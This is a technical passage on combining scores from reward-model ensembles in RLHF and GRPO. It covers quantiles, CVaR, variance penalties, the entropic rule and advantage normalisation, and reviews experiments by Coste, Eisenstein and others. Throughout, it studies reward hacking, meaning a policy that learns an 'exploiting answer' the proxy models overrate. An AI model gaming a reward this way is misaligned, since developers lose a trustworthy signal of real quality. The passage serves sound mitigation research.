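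The definition of a quantile also matters a great deal with so few scores. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, offers many methods, and its default interpolates linearly between neighbouring scores. For the 20% quantile of five scores, this default takes a point four fifths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. The exploiting answer then gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.78, which equals its mean, and beats the honest answer. The honest answer would rank first only at quantile levels below about 15%. Two teams using different definitions could both report the 20% quantile of five reward models and train on opposite rankings.

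### CVaR

A quantile does not depend on how bad the scores below it are. This is an old criticism in finance, where banks long measured risk by a quantile of their possible losses. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out that this quantile is the smallest loss among the worst cases, so two portfolios can have the same quantile and very different risks. They recommend using the average loss in those cases, also called CVaR.

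For a sample of K scores, the rule averages the lowest α·K. If α·K is not a whole number, the last score included gets the fractional part as its weight. With five scores and α at 30%, the lowest score counts fully and the second lowest counts by half, so the exploiting answer gets (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95)/1.5 = 0.383.

Because CVaR includes the low score in its average, it can reject the exploiting answer at a level where the quantile does not. At 40%, the exploiting answer's quantile is 0.95 and its CVaR is 0.525. CVaR also depends on how low the score is. If the fifth model had given the exploiting answer 0.3 instead of 0.1, the average of the two lowest scores would be 0.625 and the honest answer would lose. Even with the original 0.1, the exploiting answer wins with 0.667 if we average the three lowest scores, because two overrated scores now dilute the correct one. CVaR therefore works only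 if the low scores are low enough to outweigh the other scores in the worst share.

### Scores need a common scale

All of these rules compare one model's score with another's, which makes sense only if the models use the same scale. Reward models trained on comparisons don't automatically share a scale, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If the constants differ across an ensemble, the median and the minimum become meaningless, as Eisenstein and colleagues warn.

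Suppose the one model that gave the exploiting answer a low score now scores every answer to this prompt a full point higher. Its score for the exploiting answer becomes 1.1, and the ensemble's minimum for that answer becomes 0.95. The honest answer's minimum is still 0.6, so the minimum now ranks the exploiting answer higher, even though each model ranks the two answers as it did before. Variance fails in the same way, because the exploiting answer's scores now agree closely and the honest answer's don't. Only the mean ranks the answers as before, because both answers' means rise by 0.2.

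Eisenstein's group solve this by adding a small term to the training loss, the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. This pulls each pair of scores towards a mean of zero, which fixes the constant. Models trained on ratings of single responses don't need the correction.

Stretching the scale is a separate problem, and it affects the variance penalty most. If we multiply all scores by ten, the mean, the quantiles, CVaR and the minimum also grow tenfold, so their rankings stay the same, but the variance grows a hundredfold. With a penalty weight of 1, the honest answer then gets 6.04 and the exploiting one −3.76, whereas the same weight ranked the exploiting answer first on the original scale. A weight that worked in one experiment is therefore no guide to another unless the scores have a similar spread. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, as Eisenstein's group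 do, avoids this because the standard deviation scales with the scores. In the example, any multiple above 0.53 puts the honest answer first.

### Subtracting the variance

The variance-penalised rule combines the mean with a charge for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · (1/K) · Σ (r_i − mean)²

The variance penalty assumes that scorers disagree more about overrated responses than about others. Coste's group expects it to help when a single faulty model rates a bad response highly and the rest do not. In the five-score example, four models are faulty, but the penalty still works if its weight λ is large enough. The exploiting answer leads by 0.16 in mean score, but its variance is 0.1156, compared with 0.0016 for the honest answer. The honest answer therefore ranks higher when λ exceeds 0.16/0.114, or about 1.4.

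Unlike the rules based on the lowest scores, variance counts a score above the mean the same as one equally far below it. If an ensemble's reward is the mean minus the variance, a response can therefore lose reward because one model scored it higher. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats a known example with four equally likely payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the 4 becomes a 5, the mean rises from 2.5 to 2.75, but the variance rises from 1.25 to about 2.19, so the mean minus the variance falls from 1.25 to about 0.56.

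The problem appears only when the highest score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). For the exploiting answer, that excess is 0.17, so λ can be at most about 2.9. The weights that are both safe and useful in the example therefore run from 1.4 to 2.9, which isn't a wide range given that it will differ for another pair of answers.

### The entropic rule as a game against an adversary

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami and colleagues derive three of the rules above, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, from a single formula.

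Let p be the distribution of scores for one response. For an ensemble of five, each score has a probability of 1/5. We don't fully trust p, so we imagine an adversary who may replace it with another distribution Q in order to make the expected reward as low as possible. Without any restriction, the adversary would put all the probability on the lowest score. To prevent this, we charge a price for departing from p, namely β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The cautious reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

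r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To find the best Q, we take the derivative with respect to the probability Q(r) of each score and set it to zero, with a multiplier ν to ensure that the probabilities add up to 1:

r + β · (log Q(r) + 1) − β · log p(r) − ν = 0

Solving for Q(r) gives

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

So the adversary keeps the same scores but shifts probability towards the low ones, and the shift is exponential in the score. C only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get the value of r̃, we need the price of this shift. From the last formula, log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity under Q*, so

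β · KL(Q* ‖ p) = −E_Q*[r] − β · log C

When we add the expected reward E_Q*[r], it cancels, and what remains is

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This is the entropic rule. It is never above the mean, and it equals the mean only if all scores agree.

For the exploiting answer with β at 0.5, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 58%, which lowers the expected reward from 0.78 to 0.459. The penalty for this shift adds 0.172, giving the total of about 0.630 shown in the table. The adversary can barely lower the honest answer's expected reward, because even its lowest scores are close to its mean.

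The same formula also has an economic interpretation. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) describes it as the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility. A decision maker whose utility for reward r is −exp(−r/β) would be indifferent between the uncertain score and a certain score of r̃. In this interpretation, β sets how risk-averse the decision maker is, and no adversary needs to be assumed.

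We could also give the adversary a fixed budget instead of a price. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with errors in a model of the environment, derives both versions. With a budget ε, the cautious reward is

max over β > 0 of { −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)] − β · ε }

so the method in effect chooses a different β for each response. The two versions can rank responses differently. If the budget is 0.343, which is what the adversary spent on the exploiting answer above, that answer gets 0.459, because the cost no longer counts in its favour. The honest answer gets 0.6 and wins, although it lost when the adversary paid a price with β at 0.5. For an ensemble of five, a budget of log 5, or about 1.61, is already enough to move all the probability to the lowest score, and the rule becomes the minimum.

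### Mean, minimum and variance penalty as special cases

If β is very large, any departure from p is too expensive. Q* stays at p, and the entropic rule gives the mean.

If β is very small, the adversary can move almost freely. Hahami and colleagues show what happens by taking the lowest score out of the formula:

r̃ = r_min − β · log( (1/K) · Σ exp(−(r_i − r_min)/β) )

As β shrinks, every term with a score above the minimum goes to zero. The average inside the logarithm approaches m/K, where m is the number of scorers that gave the lowest score. Its logarithm stays finite, so multiplying it by β gives a term that goes to zero, leaving only r_min. *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) proves the same limit for a different use of ensembles. When β is small and one scorer out of five gives the lowest score, r̃ is about 1.61β above the minimum.

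The variance penalty appears if the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The entropic rule is then exactly

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β). For any other distribution, these are the first two terms of a series whose next term is κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean. This term is negative if a few scores lie far below the rest, as they do for the exploiting answer. How much the missing terms matter can be seen by computing the exploiting answer's reward both ways:

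| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Entropic rule | Variance-penalised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.630 | 0.664 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.261 | 0.202 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 0.164 | −0.665 |

The honest answer scores between 0.60 and 0.62 under both rules throughout. At moderate values of β, the variance penalty is too lenient because it does not account for how lopsided the rewards are. The entropic rule ranks the honest answer first once β falls below about 0.47, while the variance penalty does so only below about 0.36.

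At small values of β, the variance penalty is too harsh, and in the last row the penalized score is far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues warn about this and note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value, since an average of scores between 0.1 and 0.95 can't be negative. Wang and colleagues explain that the variance penalty also corresponds to a game against an adversary who reweights the outcomes, but this adversary may use negative weights. A negative weight on a high score makes that score count against the response, so raising a score can lower the result. Forbidding negative weights amounts to capping the highest scores before applying the penalty, so that raising a score above the cap has no effect on the result.

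Hahami and colleagues propose setting λ to 1/(2β) instead of tuning it, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty that already keeps the policy close to its reference model. This is somewhat reasonable, because a weaker KL penalty calls for more caution. But they acknowledge that the policy's coefficient and the adversary's serve different purposes, and they equate the two for simplicity. The derivation works equally well with any other coefficient for the adversary. With the β of 0.04 that DeepSeek used for GRPO, the proposal gives a λ of 12.5, and the table shows that the variance penalty no longer makes sense at that value.

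The paper is theoretical and reports no training experiments. It suggests that the variance penalty's success in practice means that the scores of real ensembles are reasonably symmetric with a single peak. This doesn't follow, because the exploiting answer's scores are neither symmetric nor single-peaked, and a variance penalty with a weight of 2 still ranks that answer correctly. The minimum did worse than the alternatives in the experiments of Eisenstein's group. That result is consistent with the theory, since the minimum discards every score but one, but the theory would not have predicted it for a particular ensemble. The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but which assumption fits a given set of reward models has to be determined empirically.

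### Five scores are very few

The five scores are usually only a small sample from the distribution, though everything above treats them as the whole of it. Most of the cautious rules depend on the distribution's spread or lower tail, which are both harder to estimate than the mean.

For K normally distributed scores, the typical relative error of the sample variance is √(2/(K−1)). Hahami and colleagues calculate that this is about 71% for five scores. It is still 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200. If the scores for a response have a true standard deviation of 0.2, their true variance is 0.04, but the sample variance from an ensemble of five may easily be 0.012 or 0.068.

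With a large λ, this error becomes the main source of noise in the reward. If λ is 5, the correct penalty for that response is 0.2, with a typical error of about 0.14, while the mean of the five scores has a typical error of only 0.09. Two responses with equal quality and equal underlying uncertainty can therefore get quite different rewards. The standard deviation is easier to estimate, with a relative error roughly half as large.

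The divisor used to calculate the variance also affects the aggregate score. Coste et al. divide the sum of squares by K, while Hahami et al. divide by K − 1, which removes the bias in the variance estimate but makes it 25% larger for five scores. With λ at 5, the exploiting answer's aggregate score is 0.202 when dividing by K and 0.058 when dividing by K − 1. The latter is below the lowest individual score.

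The entropic rule has a different weakness, which is that estimating it from a sample gives a reward that is too high on average, so the rule is less cautious than intended. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The sample average inside the logarithm is correct on average, but because the logarithm is concave, its expected value is lower than the logarithm of the true average, and the minus sign turns this into an overestimate. Suppose that reward models of a certain kind give the exploiting answer 0.1 with a probability of 20% and 0.95 otherwise. With β at 0.1, the correct entropic reward is 0.26, but applying the formula to the scores of five such models drawn at random gives 0.47 on average. Most of the gap comes from the third of all ensembles in which no model gives the low score. Every score in those ensembles is 0.95, so no rule that uses only their scores can do better.

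This bias differs between responses, so it doesn't cancel out when training compares them. It is largest where low scores are rare but severe, which is the kind of response pessimistic aggregation is meant to catch. The bias shrinks slowly as samples are added. Sadana and colleagues simulate an insurer who estimates the entropic risk of a loss from past cases, and the more risk-averse insurers still underestimate it significantly with 500 cases. Their remedy is to fit a distribution that represents the tail, estimate the bias by simulating from it, and correct for that bias, but five scores provide very little data for fitting a tail.

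Of these two imperfect estimators, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five scores give an even worse estimate of the higher terms of the series than of the variance. This is reasonable when β is large compared with the spread of the scores. When β is small, the variance penalty, unlike the other estimator, drops below every observed score, so it seems sensible at least to use the minimum score as a floor. For distributions with heavy tails, where a single extreme score can dominate the exponential average, Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR instead.

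### When uncertainty raises the reward

The formula also has an optimistic version, with both minus signs removed:

r̃ = β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]

Hahami and colleagues derive the formula r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)] by treating training as inference. They define an event, "this response is optimal", and assume that its probability is exp(r/β) for a response with reward r, after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. If r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of exp(r/β) over the distribution of scores. Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, then gives a policy proportional to the reference model times this average. The usual optimum is proportional to the reference model times exp(r̃/β), so equating the two factors gives the formula. Its value is never below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it is μ + σ²/(2β), whereas the cautious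 rule subtracts the same term. With β at 0.5, the exploiting answer's reward rises from a mean of 0.78 to 0.86, while the honest answer's stays at 0.62.

Used alone, each reward model would multiply a response's probability by exp(r_i/β). The aggregation rules differ in how they average these factors across the five models in the ensemble. The optimistic rule takes their arithmetic mean, the mean reward corresponds to their geometric mean, and the entropic rule corresponds to their harmonic mean, which a single small factor can pull down. If β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns equal probability to both answers, the same scores produce different optimal policies under the three rules. The exploiting answer is about 20 times as likely as the honest one under the optimistic rule and about 5 times as likely under the mean. Under the entropic rule, the honest answer is about 34 times as likely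 as the exploiting one.

The distribution of scores doesn't determine whether to use the optimistic or the pessimistic version. The paper calls the optimistic version Bayesian-optimal when robustness is not a concern, but this depends on the assumption that the probability of being optimal is exponential in the reward. If the aim is the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty, the posterior mean is again the best choice, because the objective is linear in r, provided that the distribution is right. The reason for pessimism is a suspicion that the distribution is wrong in a way the policy will learn to exploit.

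The case for optimism depends largely on whether mistakes get corrected. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that tries an overrated action receives the real reward and corrects its estimate, so trying uncertain actions is a good way to learn. A policy trained against a fixed ensemble gets the same inflated score each time it repeats an overrated response, and nothing corrects the error. But if people regularly label the policy's latest responses and the developer retrains the reward models on those labels, responses that the models score differently are among the most useful to label, and a strictly pessimistic policy would rarely produce them.

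## How an aggregated score changes the policy gradient

In GRPO, a cautious score reaches the policy only through the advantage, which compares each response with the others in its group. Suppose response i has a mean score of m_i, and the cautious rule subtracts a discount c_i from it. For the variance-penalised rule the discount is λ·V_i, where V_i is the variance of the scores. The advantage is then

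A_i = [ (m_i − m̄) − (c_i − c̄) ] / s

where m̄ and c̄ are the group's averages and s is the standard deviation of its cautious rewards.

An equal discount for every response cancels, because c_i − c̄ is then zero and s doesn't change. A common factor also cancels, since lowering every reward in the group by 20% shrinks both the numerator and s by 20%. Pessimism therefore acts only through differences in uncertainty between responses to the same prompt.

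This matters most late in training. Once the policy writes every answer to a prompt in the style that the reward models overrate, all the answers in the group have roughly the same variance, so the variance penalty cancels out. Only the KL penalty then pulls the policy away from that style. A cautious rule can therefore discourage the style only while the group still contains other kinds of answer.

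### A group of four

A group can contain the honest and exploiting answers from the earlier example, along with a good answer and a weak one. The last four columns give the answers' advantages for different weights λ of the variance penalty, where λ = 0 is the plain mean.

| Answer | Scores from models 1 to 5 | Mean | Variance | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
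| Good | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.0008 | +0.71 | +1.05 | +1.31 | +0.88 |
| Honest | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.0016 | −0.10 | +0.11 | +0.34 | +0.64 |
| Weak | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0050 | −1.59 | −1.63 | −1.46 | +0.16 |
| Exploiting | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.1156 | +0.98 | +0.47 | −0.20 | −1.67 |

Under the mean, the exploiting answer has the largest positive advantage. With λ at 1, the good answer has a higher reward, but the update still makes the exploiting answer more likely. Even at 1.5, where the exploiting answer ranks third of four, its advantage is +0.14 because the weak answer lowers the group's average. Its advantage becomes negative only above about 1.7. In best-of-N selection, a λ of 0.35 would have been enough, since the exploiting answer only has to score below the good one. A weight tuned for selection may therefore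 be much too small for training.

The penalty on one answer also changes the advantages of the others. With λ at 2, the honest answer's reward falls by only 0.003, but its advantage rises from −0.10 to +0.34 because the exploiting answer no longer raises the average.

In the last column the weak answer gets a positive advantage, although all five models agree that it is weak. Dividing by s fixes the total size of the advantages (their squares always add up to the size of the group), so one heavily penalised answer accounts for most of it. The gap between the good answer and the weak one shrinks from 2.30 to 0.72. As λ grows without limit, the advantages of the good, honest and weak answers approach +0.61, +0.59 and +0.53, and the policy learns almost nothing except to write answers on which the models agree.

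### Groups in which all scores are equal, or nearly

A strict rule can also give every response the same low score, in which case the prompt's rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. Suppose two of eight sampled solutions are correct, five judges each independently accept a correct solution 80% of the time, and at least one judge rejects each wrong solution. Under the minimum, a correct solution scores 1 only if all five judges accept it, which happens 33% of the time. In 45% of such groups, both correct solutions are rejected and all eight rewards are zero. Taking the second-lowest verdict instead reduces this to 7%, provided at least two judges reject each wrong solution. With the mean, the rewards nearly always differ within the group, so the policy can still learn from the prompt.

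Some training setups hide this loss. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO for theorem proving, keeps a buffer of samples with nonzero advantage and updates the model only when the buffer is full. With a strict rule, the buffer would fill with samples from easier prompts, on which some solution still passes every judge. Each batch would look normal, and the only visible sign of the loss would be that filling the buffer takes more samples.

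When the scores are nearly equal, the opposite happens. If four answers have the same mean score and variances of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003, their rewards differ by at most 0.0002 with λ at 0.1, but after the division the last answer gets −1.73 and the others +0.58. With λ at 10, the advantages are exactly the same. When the means tie, a smaller positive λ therefore doesn't reduce the penalty's effect on the update, or the effect of noise in a variance estimated from five scores.

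Variants without the division avoid this, since a small difference in reward stays a small difference in advantage. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to prefer them. It studies a model that predicts the probability of a random event and receives the log-likelihood of the outcome as its reward. When the predictions lean towards "yes", their rewards are more spread out if the event does not occur. The division therefore shrinks the updates from the cases that penalize overconfidence, and GRPO drives the model towards overconfident predictions. Without the division, the advantages stayed approximately unbiased. A variance penalty could cause a similar distortion, because one very uncertain answer gives its group a large s, which shrinks the updates from all the other answers in the group.

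### Calibrating the scorers

Scores must be on a common scale before the minimum is taken, because normalising afterwards can't correct a mismatch. If model 5 scored every answer to this prompt one point higher, as in the earlier example, the minimum would use the wrong model's score before normalisation, and the exploiting answer's advantage would go from −1.36 to +1.34.

Differences in spread also cause problems. If one model's scores run from −5 to 5 and the others' from 0 to 1, the minimum is that model's score whenever that score is negative. That model alone then determines the reward on about half the answers and rarely affects it on the rest.

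The training term that Eisenstein and colleagues use fixes the offset, but it can only be applied while training the reward models. With finished reward models, one can standardise each model's scores on a fixed collection of answers. This removes an overall shift or difference in scale, but not an offset that varies from prompt to prompt. Subtracting each reward model's average score for a few reference-model answers to the same prompt removes that offset too, but requires scoring those answers.

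### Aggregating first or normalising first

Another way to put the scorers on a common scale is to normalise each one within the group before combining them. *GDPO* (2026) introduced this order for rewards that measure different things. It computes a separate group advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. Applied to an ensemble, this method removes any offset or stretch in a single model's scores, even one that varies by prompt.

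The table shows how the order affects the four answers. The last row shows a different approach, which shrinks the exploiting answer's advantage to a tenth.

| Procedure | Good | Honest | Weak | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, then normalise | +1.15 | +0.73 | −0.52 | −1.36 |
| The same, with model 5 one point higher | +0.27 | −0.16 | −1.45 | +1.34 |
| Normalise each model, take the minimum, normalise again | +1.43 | +0.44 | −0.84 | −1.03 |
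| Mean, then normalise, then shrink | +0.71 | −0.10 | −1.59 | +0.10 |

The second normalisation in the third row is easy to forget, but it matters because the minimum of normalised scores, unlike their sum, doesn't average zero over the group. Without it, the four advantages would be +0.27, −0.48, −1.45 and −1.60, so the update would push down the probability of three of the four answers, including the honest one. A shared offset cancels when averaged over many samples, but in a small group it adds noise that a baseline is supposed to remove.

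Normalising first also gives every model the same influence in every group, even when its scores barely distinguish the answers. If a model scores four answers 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, normalising turns these into −0.58 three times and +1.73. Taking the minimum across models may then give a good answer a reward of −0.58. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which trains with GDPO, relies on the small constant in the denominator to stabilise near-constant rewards. That helps only if the constant is large compared with the noise, and the standard deviation in this example is 0.004.

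Aggregating first also has problems when the rewards measure different things. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning sheet music into programs, warns that the components with the highest variance can dominate the sum. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs* points out that rewards that move in opposite directions can cancel until the sum is almost constant, and normalizing the sum then amplifies noise. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that summing first gives many different combinations of rewards the same advantage, which it counts as lost information.

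That last objection matters little for an ensemble. It is important to know which reward was high when one measures correctness and another brevity, but when five models estimate the same quality, which model gave which score is mostly noise that aggregation is meant to discard. Aggregating first therefore seems the better default for ensembles on a trustworthy common scale, and normalising first is mainly useful when the scale could not be calibrated.

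### Shrinking the advantage instead of the score

A correction for uncertainty can also come after the normalisation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) leaves the score unchanged and multiplies each advantage by a weight that approaches zero as the score becomes more uncertain.

Down-weighting an uncertain answer can only shrink its advantage towards zero, whereas lowering its reward estimate can make the advantage negative. With a weight, the policy therefore stops learning an overrated answer, but does not learn to avoid it. A correct but unusual solution no longer risks being made less likely because it is unusual. If an uncertain answer has a low score, the weight makes training reduce its probability less than it would under the mean reward, whereas a variance penalty would make training reduce it more.

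The weakness is that the overrated answer still counts in the average. Pan and colleagues give an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A bloated answer gets a spurious score of 20, which raises the group's mean to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bloated one gets +1.66. Their weight would bring the bloated answer's advantage close to zero, but the good answer's advantage would remain negative because their formula keeps the plain group mean. In the table above, the honest answer's advantage stays at −0.10 for the same reason.

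If all answers in a group are equally uncertain, subtracting a penalty has no effect because the penalty cancels, whereas shrinking by a weight makes the whole update smaller. Pan and colleagues write that their formula reduces to standard GRPO in this case, but strictly it reduces to GRPO times a factor below one. That factor is useful because it lets prompts with reliable scores count for more in the batch. They tested the reward model's predictions and left policy training to future work, so their experiments don't show how well the weights work in practice.

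### How much pessimism

The first formula gives the weight that a variance penalty needs in a given group. An answer with above-average variance gets a negative advantage once

λ > (m_i − m̄) / (V_i − V̄)

In the group of four, this threshold is 1.7 for the exploiting answer, and the weak answer's advantage turns positive at about 9.1. A developer who has some groups with known exploits and known good answers can compute such thresholds before training, with almost no extra computation because the scores already exist. Exploits that the policy has not yet found may need a different weight.

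A quantile level offers less control because, with five scores and no interpolation, it has only five distinct settings, and moving from one to the next can reverse the ranking.

The right amount of pessimism also depends on the KL penalty. Both keep the policy away from inaccurately scored answers, but the KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including improvements. Eisenstein's group note that it doesn't directly address errors in the reward model, and that we want the policy to depart where we can be confident of a gain. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, preventing overoptimisation with the KL penalty alone required a coefficient of 0.2 and reduced performance considerably. With the minimum or the variance penalty, 0.01 was enough. Their main runs used a λ of 0.5, and most reasonable values worked about equally well.

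Hahami and colleagues propose setting λ to 1/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient. In those runs, this would have given a λ of 50, a hundred times the value that worked. The rule does, however, handle units correctly. If we multiply all scores by ten, β must also grow tenfold to give the same optimal policy, so λ falls to a tenth. The variance grows a hundredfold, so the penalty grows tenfold, in proportion to the scores.

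GRPO breaks this property. It divides the reward by s but not the KL term, so relative to the original rewards the KL coefficient is roughly β·s. In the group of four with λ at 2, s is 0.126, so DeepSeek's β of 0.04 acts like 0.005. This effective coefficient changes with s from group to group, so there is no single β to put into the formula. Multiplying the scores by ten also no longer calls for a new β, so the tied λ would stay the same and the penalty would become ten times too strong.

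There are two more reasons not to tie λ to β. Many reasoning runs drop the KL penalty, which would make λ infinite. Hahami's group also say that the tie requires a calibrated variance, and they suspect that a freely chosen λ partly makes up for a variance that is too large or too small. If the members of an ensemble share most of their errors, their variance understates the real uncertainty, and tuning λ can correct for this while a fixed formula can't. Hahami's group also allow a multiple of β in place of β, but then someone has to tune the multiple.

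A looser connection to the KL divergence is more convincing. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a standard inequality. If h is the size of the scoring error, π the policy and π₀ the reference model, then for any t > 0

E_π[h] ≤ (1/t) · [ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(t·h)] ]

The last term depends only on the reference model, so it stays constant during training, and the bound on the error grows with the distance from that model. Their method, which guards against regret rather than low reward, therefore sets its caution to a base value plus a multiple of the current KL divergence. The base value comes from a pilot in which the training reward model and a stronger one score the same answers from the initial policy. Because the bound is only an upper limit, the actual error may grow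 more slowly or in jumps. But the bound suggests starting with little caution, while the policy still writes the kind of answer the reward models were trained on, and adding more as it moves away. Copying the pilot requires a second, better reward model that takes too much compute to train on directly.

### Signs of too much pessimism

A falling proxy reward does not reliably indicate a worse policy. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), adding the uncertainty penalty lowered the proxy score but raised the score from the stronger "gold" model that stood in for the true reward. The paper suggests that the penalty kept the policy from exploring unfamiliar answers, both good and bad. The higher gold score indicates that avoiding the bad answers was worth missing the good ones, which could not be determined from the proxy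 score alone.

Logging the mean score and the discount separately is more informative. The policy is at least improving by the models' estimate if the cautious reward rises because the mean score rises, but it is learning to be predictable if the reward rises only because the discount falls.

The variance among the reward models' scores, tracked during training, is a good indicator of whether the variance penalty is well set. Coste et al. trained reward models on data with a quarter of the labels flipped. When PPO optimized the mean score, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold. With a variance penalty (λ = 0.1), it grew by only about 20%. Strong growth suggests that the policy is finding answers on which the models disagree, and that the penalty is too weak. A variance well below its starting value suggests that the policy has retreated to the safest answers, though it could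 also have learned to write clearer ones.

The most direct way to check a cautious rule is to use prompts with known answers and compute each group's advantages twice from the same scores, once with the mean and once with the cautious rule. The useful measure is how many answers change from a positive to a negative advantage when switching from the mean to the cautious rule. The caution is working if most of these answers are wrong, but if many are correct, it is suppressing solutions the policy should learn. The count shows this before the policy's accuracy falls. The share of groups in which every advantage is zero is also worth logging by difficulty, because a strict rule removes the training signal from the hardest prompts first.

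These checks don't replace a comparison with a run trained on the plain mean, with both runs judged by an evaluator that neither trains on. In the benchmark that Wang, Liu and Blanchet used, a standard worst-case method never reached the held-out reward of ordinary GRPO, so its pessimism reduced that reward more than the hacking it was meant to prevent.

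## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Comparing a cautious rule with the mean requires measuring the true reward throughout training, and paying people to judge every version of every policy is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by using a large reward model in place of people. This gold model labels the better of two responses, smaller proxy reward models train on those labels, and the policy trains on the proxies' scores. The gold model also scores the policy's responses, but only for evaluation. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the proxy score usually keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls.

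These experiments treat the gold model's score as the true reward, so they can show when reward hacking begins. But they show only hacking that exploits a difference between the proxy and the gold model. If both models overrate confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident will seem to improve.

The experiments below concern chat, short instructions, summaries and film reviews. None trains a model on maths, code or other reasoning tasks, and none uses a verifier. The two studies that compare aggregation rules capped answers at 256 and 128 tokens, much shorter than most worked solutions to a hard problem.

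### Three rules on the same ensemble

Coste and colleagues were the first to compare the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in this way. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. For each of 46,000 instructions, the initial policy generated two responses and the gold model labeled one as preferred. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a quarter of these labels, because human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

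Each ensemble consisted of five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, including the same flipped labels. They differed only in the random initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

Coste's group first tested the aggregation rules on best-of-N selection, with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The KL divergence between this selection and the initial policy is log N − (N−1)/N, or about 8.4 for 12,500 responses. Increasing the divergence by one more unit would take about 2.7 times as many responses, and the largest setting already needed about 700 GPU hours.

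With clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold score under best-of-N by about 30% over the average single proxy, and none led to overoptimisation. Pessimism therefore added little over averaging. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but the gold score eventually declined with the mean rule, though not with the minimum or the variance penalty.

These percentages are hard to interpret because adding a constant to all gold scores would change them. Win rates don't have this problem. The next table shows win rates with noisy labels, meaning how often an ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

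| Optimiser | Size of each proxy | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-N, most of the gain over a single proxy came from averaging, and the variance penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Under PPO, averaging helped less and the variance penalty added 7 or 8 points. With the smallest proxies, the policy trained on the mean was barely better than one trained on a single proxy. The minimum did about as well as the variance penalty, with win rates of 58.3% for best-of-N on the 44-million-parameter proxies and 57.9% for PPO on the smallest ones. The win rates under PPO varied by 3 or 4 points depending on which single proxy they were measured against, so the size of the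 advantage is uncertain.

One would expect this pattern if pessimism matters more under stronger optimisation, since PPO can move the policy much further than best-of-N selection can. Tests on best-of-N may therefore understate the benefit of pessimism in training.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Coste's group extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty of 0.01, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best values. This stability is useful in practice because a developer without a gold model can't tell when to stop training.

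The results held up fairly well when other conditions changed. The ensembles still helped with 35% label noise, and with proxies almost as large as the policy. Adding a fourth proxy helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

One result supports using ensembles, whichever rule combines their rewards. The single proxy with the highest validation loss (the worst at predicting held-out choices) did not lead to overoptimisation, but some proxies with lower losses did. A developer therefore can't avoid overoptimisation by training five proxies and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss.

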